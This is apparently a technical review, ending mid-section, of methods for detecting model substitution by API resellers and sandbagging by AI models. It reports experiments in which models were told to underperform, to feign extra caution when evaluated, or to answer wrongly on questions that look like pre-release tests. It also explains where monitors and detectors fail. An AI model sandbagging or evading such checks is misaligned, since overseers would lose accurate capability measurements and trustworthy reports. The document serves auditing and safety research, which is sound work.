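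Suppose the model chooses each token of a 30-token answer from the three in the table, with their original probabilities. It would typically use the three tokens about 20, 7 and 3 times. The expected total surprisal is 25.0, with a standard deviation of 3.6. An answer that used them 14, 7 and 9 times would have a total surprisal of 37.2 and a z of about 3.4.

Next, the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one that brings the sum of all the z scores closest to zero. This is the effective temperature. It may differ from the temperature the provider set, because it also absorbs part of the effect of penalties and system prompts. A modest amount of substitution barely changes it. In one setting, it rose from 0.50 to 0.57 when a substitute wrote 10% of the answers.

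The auditor then counts the answers with a z above 3 at that temperature. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. The threshold is the highest 95th percentile of the count across these configurations. The auditor raises an alarm only if the count in an audit of 200 requests exceeds this threshold.

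If z followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest batch of 200 answers would contain about 0.3 with a z above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 such answers. A substitute that writes 10% of the batch contributes about 20 answers, so roughly a third or more of them must have a z above 3. Without the correction for temperature, the thresholds would be even higher. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1 instead, power fell to zero in three of the four main settings.

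### How well the composite test works

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They sent two types of request. One had a fixed temperature and a limit of 30 tokens, while the other used the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400 tokens. To measure the test's power to detect a substitute model, they mixed answers from a substitute with answers from the genuine model. The main substitutes were the previous release of Qwen and a relative of Gemma that uses only part of its weights for each token.

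| Model and length of answer | Highest false positive rate at any endpoint | Power against 10% substitution, 200 requests | Same, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody outside the providers can confirm that all 26 endpoints were honest, but a dishonest one would probably have raised the measured false positive rate, so the low rates are reassuring. The 6.9% rate is above the calibration's 5% target, which suggests that one provider's settings fell outside the simulated ones.

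The results depend heavily on the set of configurations. When the researchers left out the five with penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. An honest provider with unusual settings can also still look dishonest. The researchers had excluded ten endpoints from the 26 because these used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. One that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Several Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short answers but failed between 14% and 53% of audits on long ones.

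Across all the substitutes tested, power against 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. All three failures involved the previous release of Qwen. With short answers, power was 33% or 42%, depending on who served the older model. With long answers from the developer's platform, it was zero, and it never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Long answers from the same model were much easier to detect when another provider served it. One possible explanation is that the developer's default settings produce very predictable text, which the test can't catch because it counts only answers that are more surprising than expected.

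Under the same rule, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test had zero power on the short answers. With 200 requests, Model Equality Testing had only two answers per prompt from each side. But it also had zero power in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, even when a substitute wrote a quarter of them. Both tests compare the whole batch with a reference, and a few odd answers change the batch less than some honest settings do. These results come from the developers of a competing method, and they don't show that either test would miss a complete swap.

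An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 US cents and also needs two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. But the auditor has to score the whole vocabulary. Using only the 20 most likely tokens reduced the test's power on long Qwen answers from 69% to 8%, so the log probabilities that some providers return can't replace access to the weights.

### How a conversation changes the fingerprint

All these tests used requests with no earlier conversation, but many people have long exchanges with a model, in which each reply depends on the messages before it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) shows that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up that model's style. The study used eight-turn conversations that began with real users' requests. In some, one model wrote the first four replies and another took over. A classifier trained to recognise 11 models then predicted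 which model had written the fifth reply.

When one model took over a conversation from another, the classifier's log odds for the earlier model rose by 6.5 on average, multiplying the odds by more than 600. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of its replies that the classifier recognised as not Sonnet's fell from 97% to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the share fell from 87% to 54%.

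To find the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies but kept the user's next request the same. Paraphrasing the replies with another model removed 2.7 to 4.3 of the 6.5. Rewriting them in a third model's style pulled the next reply towards that model. Copying doesn't explain the effect, since only about 1% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences came from the earlier conversation. The effect was still strong six turns after the change of model.

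A reseller could exploit this by using the genuine model for the first few replies and a cheaper one for the rest. Customers' software resends the entire conversation with every message, so later turns cost more. In Tian's data, switching after the fourth of eight turns cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

Long conversations also make honest models fail tests. Tian asked nine models to flip a coin or choose random numbers, in new conversations and after four turns of their own earlier conversation. A threshold set to flag 5% of honest cases in new conversations would have flagged Gemma 3 27B in 100% of the long ones, and MiniMax M3, Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen3 32B in between 24% and 53%. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

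Model Equality Testing did no better with references from new conversations. Across all nine models, it rejected the honest model in 55% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 1% to 11% when both samples came from new conversations. An auditor therefore can't compare a customer's ordinary conversations with a reference sample from standalone prompts. This doesn't undermine earlier audits that used the same standalone prompts on both sides.

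Factual questions near the limits of a model's knowledge worked better. Tian used a reduced version of an existing method, keeping only questions that the genuine model answered consistently and allowing for how often its answers normally varied. The test flagged 3% of honest conversations and 97% of those where a substitute model had taken over. One of the three models gave only six usable answers, too few for the method to work.

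### Ranking a reply among genuine ones

Tian's main remedy, LINEUP, gives the genuine model the same conversation history as the model under test. At each turn the auditor wants to check, the auditor sends the conversation so far and the user's new message to the official model m times. A scoring program then rates how closely each of these replies, and the reply from the reseller, resembles the genuine model. The reseller's reply gets the value

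u = (a + V(b + 1)) / (m + 1)

where a is the number of official replies with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies and no ties, a reseller's reply that scores below all of them gets a u between 0 and 0.2. If it scores above three of them, u is between 0.6 and 0.8.

If the reseller is honest, all five replies come from the same model with the same history and settings. They are therefore exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. The reseller's reply has a one in five chance of taking each place, and V spreads u evenly within that place. So u is uniform between 0 and 1, and falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. This holds for any scoring program, although a poor one would miss more substitutes.

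A single turn is weak evidence. With four references, u would be below 0.05 only a quarter of the time, even if a substitute's reply always scored lowest. LINEUP therefore treats each u as a p-value and combines several turns using Fisher's method. With four turns, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is 15.5. If the substitute's replies came last every time, with u values of 0.1, the total would be 18.4, which would raise an alarm. Two values of 0.1 and two of 0.5 would total 12.0, which is below the threshold.

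Tian tested LINEUP on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, replacing each with three cheaper models. The false positive rate was 5.6% across 160 honest conversations (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.4%). After four turns, the test detected 81% of 240 conversations with a substitute. Detection rates ranged from 57% when MiniMax M3 replaced Sol to 97% for the other two Sol substitutes. An audit needs 16 extra requests to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. A maximum mean discrepancy test on the embeddings of all the replies, using the same history, detected every substitute after four turns with a false positive rate of 5%.

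Detection was weaker when the substitute wrote only some of the later replies. In tests on open-weight models, LINEUP detected about 79% of cases after eight turns if the substitute wrote half the replies, and about 35% if it wrote a quarter.

The choice of scoring program determines which changes count as suspicious. With the neural classifier, LINEUP flagged at most 14% of honest conversations after a change in temperature, truncation, system prompt or numerical precision. The probability score, which measures how likely the genuine model is to produce the text, flagged a temperature change every time. The classifier is better for checking which model is answering, while the probability score suits a customer whose contract also specifies the settings.

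### Matching the reference to the test

The auditor should collect the reference sample under the same conditions as the outputs being tested, including the prompts, conversation history, sampling settings and amount of reasoning. When some conditions are unknown, the auditor has to include the plausible ones in a composite null, which somewhat reduces the test's power. Which conditions are legitimate depends partly on what the customer was promised. The configurations in *API-TAIL* include models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so its calibration deliberately tolerates some quantisation.

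The official replies and the replies under test should also be collected at about the same time. In an earlier trial by Tian, the official replies came two to four days later, and LINEUP flagged three of 24 honest conversations. By itself, this is weak evidence that the delay mattered, since a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag three or more about 12% of the time, and the amount of reasoning also differed from the later trial. But providers do change their systems, and Tian recommends collecting both sets within the same minute. If the provider limits the number of requests, checking fewer conversations is better than leaving a longer gap.

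An auditor who suspects a developer of changing its own model can't follow this rule completely. LINEUP would compare a reseller's replies with those of whatever model the developer is serving today, so a covert fine-tune by the developer would affect both sets of replies equally and go unnoticed. To detect it, the auditor needs a reference sample from before the change and repeated measurements that show how much the outputs normally vary from day to day.

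## Looking for deliberate failure in the pattern of answers

An auditor who suspects sandbagging often has no outputs from before it began, but can still check whether the wrong answers on the test look like genuine mistakes. Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem, because some patients fake memory loss or other impairments to win compensation or avoid punishment.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

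One of their methods is symptom validity testing, which examiners first used to check claims of hearing loss. The examiner asks questions with two possible answers and tells the person to guess if unsure. Someone with a genuine impairment should get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right must have recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them.

The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) shows a person 50 drawings, then pairs each one with a new drawing and asks which of the two they saw before. If the person is guessing, the chance of k or fewer correct answers is

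P(X ≤ k) = Σⱼ C(50, j) / 2⁵⁰

where j runs from 0 to k, and C(50, j) is the number of ways of getting exactly j answers right. A guesser averages 25. The chance of 17 or fewer is about 1.6%, and the chance of 15 or fewer is about 0.3%. *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes a patient who got 26, 15 and 23 right in three rounds. Someone guessing throughout would score 15 or lower in at least one of the three rounds only about 1% of the time.

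The calculation assumes that a person who remembers nothing would find both answers equally plausible. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes how examiners checked this for a man who said he couldn't remember stabbing his girlfriend. Ten forensic psychologists picked the more plausible answer to each of 25 questions about the crime, and the examiners dropped five questions on which the psychologists clearly favoured one answer. The man got 14 of the other 20 wrong. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong just under 6% of the time.

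Someone who was guessing would score as badly as this man did less than 6% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that his amnesia was genuine, but this doesn't follow, because the chance that he was guessing also depends on the other evidence, such as his high score on a questionnaire about implausible symptoms.

Many people who feign an impairment never score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies detect 40% to 60% of feigners while clearing about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of feigners choose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% suspect that this would give them away, so they mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes below-chance scores as rare even among malingerers.

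How hard a test looks may also affect how often people score below chance. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests taken by 1,032 people with claims such as brain injury or chronic pain. On two of the tests, below-chance scores were more common in the sections that seemed harder. Perhaps people fail more items on purpose where they think failure is expected.

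Clinicians catch more feigners by using a cutoff well above chance. A score below 45 out of 50 on the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) raises suspicion, because even patients with real memory disorders usually do well on it. However, a score between chance and the cutoff is weaker evidence of feigning than a score below chance. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* notes that the meaning of scores below the cutoff but far above chance is still unclear.

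Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs in people who aim for a chance-level score. They asked 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. People trying to produce a random sequence tend to alternate too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Counting switches between right and wrong answers distinguished the students from the guessers with an AUC of 0.69. For half the students, the researchers also varied how faint the colours were, which shouldn't affect someone who can't tell them apart. In this group, counting switches was not reliably better than chance, but checking whether errors were related to faintness gave an AUC of 0.70.

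### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli tried symptom validity testing on three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level exam with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%. A system prompt told each model to underperform, as if it were much weaker. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and none of the 12 scores was significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama on law, compared with its honest score of 26.4%.

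A model is unlikely to score far below chance on such a difficult exam, even if it avoids every answer it knows. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses. To score 26.4%, it would have to know about 18% of the answers. If it deliberately got all of those wrong and guessed the rest, it would still score about 8%. Cacioli designed the test to detect scores of 6% or less, so it could easily have missed a model that avoided every answer it knew. Tests like the TOMM don't have this problem, because almost everyone knows the answers.

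A model can score lower still by choosing options it rates as implausible. When Cacioli asked for the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score on economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%, and Phi's score also fell well below chance. Both models could therefore avoid correct answers, but they largely ignored the instruction to underperform. Depending on the subject, they gave the same answer with that instruction as without it on 61% to 89% of questions. Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but its scores stayed above chance even when it was asked for the least likely answer.

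A below-chance score isn't proof of sandbagging. If an error in the auditor's software shifted every recorded answer by one letter, a capable and honest model would also score below chance.

### Answers that cluster on a few letters

Llama's scores fell because it began to favour options in the middle of the list. Cacioli measured this using normalised entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 10

where pᵢ is the share of answers given to the i-th of the ten letters. The entropy is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one. The instruction to underperform lowered Llama's entropy from 0.977 to 0.793.

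The order of the options in MMLU-Pro could have caused some of this, for instance if tempting wrong answers were more common in the middle. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by asking the same 2,000 questions again, with each question's options shifted by a random number of places and those at the end wrapping round to the start. A model's answers should move with the options if it chooses by content, but stay on the same letters if it chooses by position.

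In this second study, the instruction to sandbag lowered Llama's accuracy from 38.0% to 21.7% and its entropy from 0.972 to 0.681. The rotation hardly changed how often it used each letter:

| Letter | Share of answers, original order | Share of answers, rotated order |
|---|---|---|
| E | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| F | 17.2% | 17.5% |
| G | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| All others | 19.5% | 19.8% |

Rotating the options produced a change of 0.025 across the ten letters, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes, compared with 0.481 for the instruction to sandbag. The rotation had no significant effect on the accuracy of any model answering honestly.

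However, Cacioli's main preregistered test gave an ambiguous result. To confirm a choice by position, the test required Llama to give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions, but it did so on 37.3%. On another 19.7% the answer followed the content, and on the remaining 43.0% it followed neither. If Llama had picked letters independently each time, with the shares in the table, about 31% would have matched. The order of the options therefore had a large effect on individual answers, even though the overall preference for E stayed the same.

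Llama also seems to have used some of its knowledge. With the options rotated, it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct. Given its overall share of E answers, it must have chosen E only about 47% of the time when another letter was correct.

The clustering appeared in only one of the three models. Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points and Phi's by 2.5, and entropy stayed above 0.97 for both, so neither complied enough to test the idea. The false positive rate was also unknown, because Cacioli hadn't checked whether other unusual prompts make an honest model cluster its answers.

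Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, went on to vary the instruction. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 0.971 |
| Do badly, in vague terms | 29.9% | 0.922 |
| Sandbag | 21.7% | 0.696 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 |
| Work out the most likely answer, then choose another | 9.9% | 0.006 |

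Cacioli's screen flags a model if its entropy is below 0.90 and a single letter accounts for more than 40% of its answers. It would miss sandbagging under the vague instruction, which lowered Llama's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The newer Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same entropy, 0.921, under that instruction.

With the two-step instruction in the last row, Llama-3-8B answered "I" 99.9% of the time. It gave the same letter when the prompt specified an answer format but contained no question. So it may have failed to follow a complicated instruction rather than deliberately avoided the right answers.

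As a small check for false positives in this third study, Cacioli gave both Llama models two unusual prompts that didn't ask them to do badly. One told them to pick any option, and the other paired real options with a nonsense question. The screen flagged none of the four cases. This is only weak reassurance, since a screen with a 50% false positive rate would pass all four about 6% of the time.

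More capable models may not cluster their answers on particular letters. Cacioli points out that a model choosing its wrong answers by content could spread them evenly across the letters.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

The difficulty of the questions a model gets wrong is another clue to deliberate failure. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) lists checking difficulty among the methods for detecting feigned impairment in people. Genuine patients do worse as the questions get harder, while people who feign tend to take less account of difficulty. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which feigners scored below chance on easy items and closer to chance on harder ones.

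Item response theory (IRT), a statistical framework for analysing tests, makes it possible to measure how unusual such a pattern is. In its two-parameter form, a test-taker with ability θ answers question i correctly with probability

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination. The curve is S-shaped. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and the discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Both ability and difficulty use a scale of units called logits. If the discrimination is 1, a test-taker one logit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and one who is two logits above gets it right 88% of the time. Researchers estimate all these values from the answers of many test-takers, which in this case are language models.

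A person-fit statistic measures how well one test-taker's answers match these probabilities. The most common one is

l_z = Σᵢ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ) wᵢ / √V, where wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)) and V = Σᵢ wᵢ² Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight wᵢ is positive for questions the test-taker will probably get right and negative for those they will probably get wrong. The numerator is the log-likelihood of the answers minus its expected value, and √V is the standard deviation of that log-likelihood. A large negative l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable for someone of that ability.

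Suppose two models take a five-question test, all with a discrimination of 1, and each gets three questions right. A test-taker with an ability of 0 would average three correct answers, so both models have an estimated ability of about 0. Model A gets the three easiest questions right, and model B gets the three hardest right.

| Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 0 | Weight | Model A | A's contribution | Model B | B's contribution |
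|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 2 | Right | 0.24 | Wrong | −1.76 |
| −1 | 73% | 1 | Right | 0.27 | Wrong | −0.73 |
| −0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | Right | 0.19 | Right | 0.19 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | Wrong | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | −1 | Wrong | 0.27 | Right | −0.73 |
| Total | | | | 0.97 | | −3.03 |

Dividing the totals by the standard deviation of 0.93 gives an l_z of 1.03 for model A and −3.25 for model B. A model with an ability of 0 would produce A's exact pattern about 15% of the time and B's 0.3% of the time. Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test would make B's pattern somewhat less surprising, and some versions of IRT add a parameter for guessing.

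### Setting the cutoff from real models

If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, an auditor who wanted a false positive rate of 10% could flag every score below −1.28. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, shows why this doesn't work when the ability is estimated from the same answers. The estimate adjusts to fit the answers, which hides some of the misfit. On a long test, the variance of the top of the fraction is then not V but approximately

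V − (Σᵢ Pᵢ′wᵢ)² / I

where Pᵢ′ is the rate at which Pᵢ rises with ability, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the test pins down ability. In the five-question example, the variance falls from 0.87 to 0.76, and model B's score moves from −3.25 to −3.47. Without the correction, l_z varies less than a standard normal variable, so a cutoff of −1.28 would flag fewer than 10% of honest models and miss more dishonest ones.

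An auditor can avoid the problem by calculating l_z for many real models and choosing a cutoff from their scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They counted safe replies as correct. Their detection experiments used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, so the correct answer was to refuse.

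The experiment used a system prompt to tell a model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This was called sandbagging, but the instruction raised the model's score, making the model look safer than it was. Person-fit should respond similarly to deliberate failure, because it measures departures from the expected pattern in either direction, but detection rates might differ on a test of ability.

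In some runs the model was extra cautious about every request. In others it was cautious only in the category of harm where it was usually weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The cutoff was an l_z of −0.87, and 10% of 171 genuine models scored below it.

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% |
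| On every request | 35% |

Each rate comes from about 30 runs, so it is fairly imprecise. The auditor needs to know the difficulty and discrimination of each question, but doesn't need earlier results from the suspect model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% false positive rate as a policy choice, which an auditor could change.

Selective caution is easier to detect because it disrupts the usual order of difficulty. The model refuses requests that are usually hard for it to refuse, but still complies with requests elsewhere that are easier to refuse. Its estimated ability rises by only about 0.24 to 0.35 logits, too little to explain the new refusals.

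When the model was cautious about everything, its estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits. For questions with a discrimination of 1, that raises a 50% chance of refusal to 84% and a 20% chance to 58%. The easier questions remain easier, so the results look like those of a stricter model. However, person-fit flagged 7 of the 10 uniform runs whose prompt offered an incentive, compared with 4 of the 21 that used the other two prompts, perhaps because the models followed the incentive prompt less evenly.

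### Resembling a weaker model

A sandbagging model is therefore hardest to catch if it fails in the same way as a weaker one. Suppose a model knows all five answers in the earlier example but deliberately gets all but the easiest wrong. Its estimated ability is about −2.2, and its l_z is quite ordinary at about 0.7. To do this on a real test, the model would have to judge which questions a weaker model would miss. Llama-3-8B did this clumsily, choosing the same letter for over half its answers, but researchers can train models to imitate weaker ones far more convincingly.

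Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate can reveal this kind of sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 questions and flagged a run if the estimate had changed by more than the smallest difference a test of that length can detect.

The size of that gap depends on how informative each question is. A question's Fisher information is aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of success. Forty such questions with a discrimination of 1 have a total information of 10, so the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√10, or about 0.32 logits. Two independent estimates would have to differ by about 0.9 logits to be significant at the 5% level. Such a test would easily detect a shift of 1.69 logits, but not one of 0.3. Questions with higher discrimination would reduce the gap needed.

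The ability-shift test detected 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious about everything. Running both tests and flagging a run if either raised an alarm detected between 94% and 97% of the runs of each type. But this increases the chance of flagging an honest model.

A large change in ability can also mean that a different model is answering. The 40-question test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of 134 models on at least one benchmark. The two models in each of the other 41 pairs had similar abilities but got different results on a median of 1,052 questions. For such cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose comparing the endpoint's results question by question with stored results from the claimed model. They collected new answers from 16 endpoints to 500 questions each, and the comparison identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It didn't separate two catalogue entries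 that seemed to be serving the same weights.

This comparison has to allow for normal variation in the scores. On one benchmark, the median endpoint's results differed between repeated runs on 2.8% of questions. On another, where small changes in wording could change the score, they differed on 25%.

The ability-shift test works only if the model was trying when it took the earlier test. In the experiment, the researchers knew the earlier estimates reflected the models' usual behaviour, because their own prompt caused the change. An auditor usually can't be sure of this, and a new model has no earlier score. A genuine loss of ability after fine-tuning or quantisation could also look like sandbagging.

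Without a trusted earlier score, an auditor might try to predict a model's ability from its results on other tests, but those tests must measure closely related abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight safety benchmarks measured about three separate abilities, and that strictness in refusing requests was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness. Scores on capability benchmarks tend to be more closely correlated, so the prediction should work better there. But a model that scores well in chemistry and poorly in biology might be sandbagging on biology, or its training might have covered less of it.

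## Looking for deliberate failure by changing the test conditions

An auditor who has no trusted earlier score for a model can compare two of its current scores. The auditor tests the model twice, changing something that shouldn't affect its ability, such as the wording of the questions or whether they look like an exam. A model that isn't sandbagging should do about equally well both times. If a model gets 40% of the questions right in an exam and 75% of the same questions right in a casual chat, it probably could have answered many of the questions it got wrong in the exam.

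*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design to test whether models sandbag when they have a reason to. Each model answers data-analysis questions under plain conditions, then answers them again with a warning that a high score will count as evidence that it could falsify research, and that developers will respond with a procedure that significantly weakens it. The experiment uses only questions that the same model got right under plain conditions. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if another model reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and judges the error deliberate.

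Without that last step, honest models would also seem to sandbag. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. It will get about 80 right the first time, 20 of them by luck. If the auditor repeats only those 80, the model will miss about ten of the lucky ones and score about 87.5%. The auditor can run the plain condition twice to see how large a drop to expect from an honest model.

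### Asking the same question in several ways

Cross-Context Consistency (C³) compares a model's answers with each other, so the auditor doesn't need an answer key. *Same Question, Different Lies*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes it as a general framework and tests a simple version. The auditor asks the same question in several wordings and converts each reply into an embedding. The distance between two replies with embeddings a and b is the cosine distance,

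d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and increases as the replies diverge in meaning. The auditor then averages the distances, and a high average suggests sandbagging.

For example, the distances between pairs of replies to three wordings of a chemistry question might be 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, an average of 0.06. If the model invented a different mistake each time, the distances might be 0.20, 0.29 and 0.35, an average of 0.28.

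The method assumes that real ignorance is stable and feigned ignorance isn't. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares a sandbagging model to an employee who underperforms to avoid extra work. An employee who is really struggling makes the same mistakes every time, but one who is pretending has to decide each time where to hold back, and does so inconsistently. The paper reports that C³ still detected sandbagging in settings where other methods that use only a model's outputs failed. These included both models told to underperform and models fine-tuned to do so.

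But a model that honestly doesn't know the answer can also respond inconsistently. If it guesses at random among four options, its answers to two wordings of a question will match only 25% of the time. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses this inconsistency to judge whether an answer is credible, with a different method that is also called C3. Across six benchmarks and 16 models, it found that answers that stayed the same when the context changed were more likely to be correct.

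An honest but weak model could therefore look like a sandbagger. Suppose honest models' replies differ by an average of 0.05 on questions they get right and 0.15 on questions they get wrong. A model that gets 80% of questions right would average 0.07, and one that gets 40% right would average 0.11. An auditor who set a threshold of 0.09 after testing only the stronger model would flag the weaker one.

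C³ could also miss a sandbagger that answers very consistently, as Llama-3-8B did in Cacioli's tests, where it chose the same letter almost every time. A model that sandbagged by replying "I'm not sure" to every question would have an average distance close to zero, as would an honest model that admitted its ignorance.

### When a detector learns to recognise the model

A detector that compares the suspect model with a weaker model known to be honest may pick up on differences in their writing styles instead of the sandbagging.

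*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, shows how serious this problem can be. It tests detectors that classify text as honest or deceptive from its embedding. When the text came from a mixture of models, the detectors caught 89% of sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and sandbagging text came from the same model, they caught 2% (0% to 8%), which is what flagging 2% of all texts at random would be expected to catch.

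The detectors had learned to recognise the models' behavioural fingerprints. Suppose that all the honest text comes from model A and all the sandbagging text from model B. A classifier that identifies the model correctly 97% of the time, about as often as the one Sun and colleagues built for five chat models, will also score 97% at detecting sandbagging. It does this by flagging any text that looks like model B's, without having learned anything about sandbagging.

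| Comparison | Share of first group flagged | Share of second group flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A and sandbagging B | 3% | 97% |
| Honest A and honest B | 3% | 97% |
| Honest B and sandbagging B | 97% | 97% |

Lin and colleagues found that their detectors achieved high accuracy even when both groups were honest, as in the second row. An auditor who ran only the first comparison would miss this and think the classifier was excellent.

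They found a similar flaw in trusted monitoring, in which a model that the auditor trusts reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. The correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66, so correctness alone would account for about 44% of the variation in suspicion. Such a monitor would be unfair to an honest model that gave wrong answers because the test was too hard for it.

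The UK AI Security Institute observed the same behaviour in a monitor that could solve easy questions itself and inferred sandbagging from wrong answers. This method is unlikely to help with dangerous capabilities. The most important questions there are ones earlier models couldn't answer, so a weaker trusted monitor couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

Lin and colleagues call for future studies to compare honest and sandbagging text from the same model, control for whether the answers are correct, and check that the detector doesn't separate one honest model from another. For instance, a researcher could collect wrong answers from a password-locked model organism with and without the password, and test whether the detector can still tell the two sets apart.

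Even when all the outputs come from the same model, a system prompt that tells it to sandbag may also change its writing style, and the detector may learn to recognise that change rather than the sandbagging. The researcher can check for this by giving the model two harmless system prompts and seeing whether the detector can tell the outputs apart.

Lin and colleagues describe C³ as accounting for these confounds. It detected 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate, far better than 2%, but they still consider the problem open.

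Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to classify whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other types. Larger models often did better with no training. A detector trained on instructed sandbagging may have similar trouble with a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

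### Disguising an exam as a chat

Models are getting better at recognising tests, so an auditor can also check whether a model does worse on questions that look like an exam. One researcher took biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and made two versions of each. The formal version read like an exam question, while the casual one had the loose spelling and punctuation of an ordinary chat. Neither version included answer options, because in early trials the models took even casual questions for a test when options were listed.

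Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 200 questions in each condition. A system prompt told them to answer wrongly, without admitting it, if a question looked like part of a laboratory's testing before release. All three models were at least 50% less accurate on formally worded questions than on casually worded ones. Without the system prompt, the wording made almost no difference. When the researcher added a sentence before the casual questions saying they were part of an evaluation, accuracy again fell by at least 50%, so the models hadn't been treating most of the casual questions as tests.

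These gaps are large, but the system prompt told the models to respond to the same cue that the experiment varied. A real sandbagger might fail every biosecurity question regardless of style, which would make its two scores equally low. It might also recognise a test from something other than the wording. The accuracy figures exclude refusals, so if a model refused more questions in one style, the two scores would cover different questions.

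An auditor can detect much smaller gaps because each question appears in both versions. Only questions with different results in the two versions contribute to the gap. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions have different results, and the model gets 27 of those right only in the casual version and 13 right only in the formal one. The gap is 7 percentage points, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

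A gap of this size could still be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The experiment could rule that out by testing the same models without the system prompt, but an auditor can't switch off a real model's sandbagging to make the same comparison. As a partial substitute, the auditor can test the model on harmless subjects of similar difficulty. If formal wording lowers its scores in biosecurity but not in botany, sensitivity to wording is a less convincing explanation.

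### Damaging the weights

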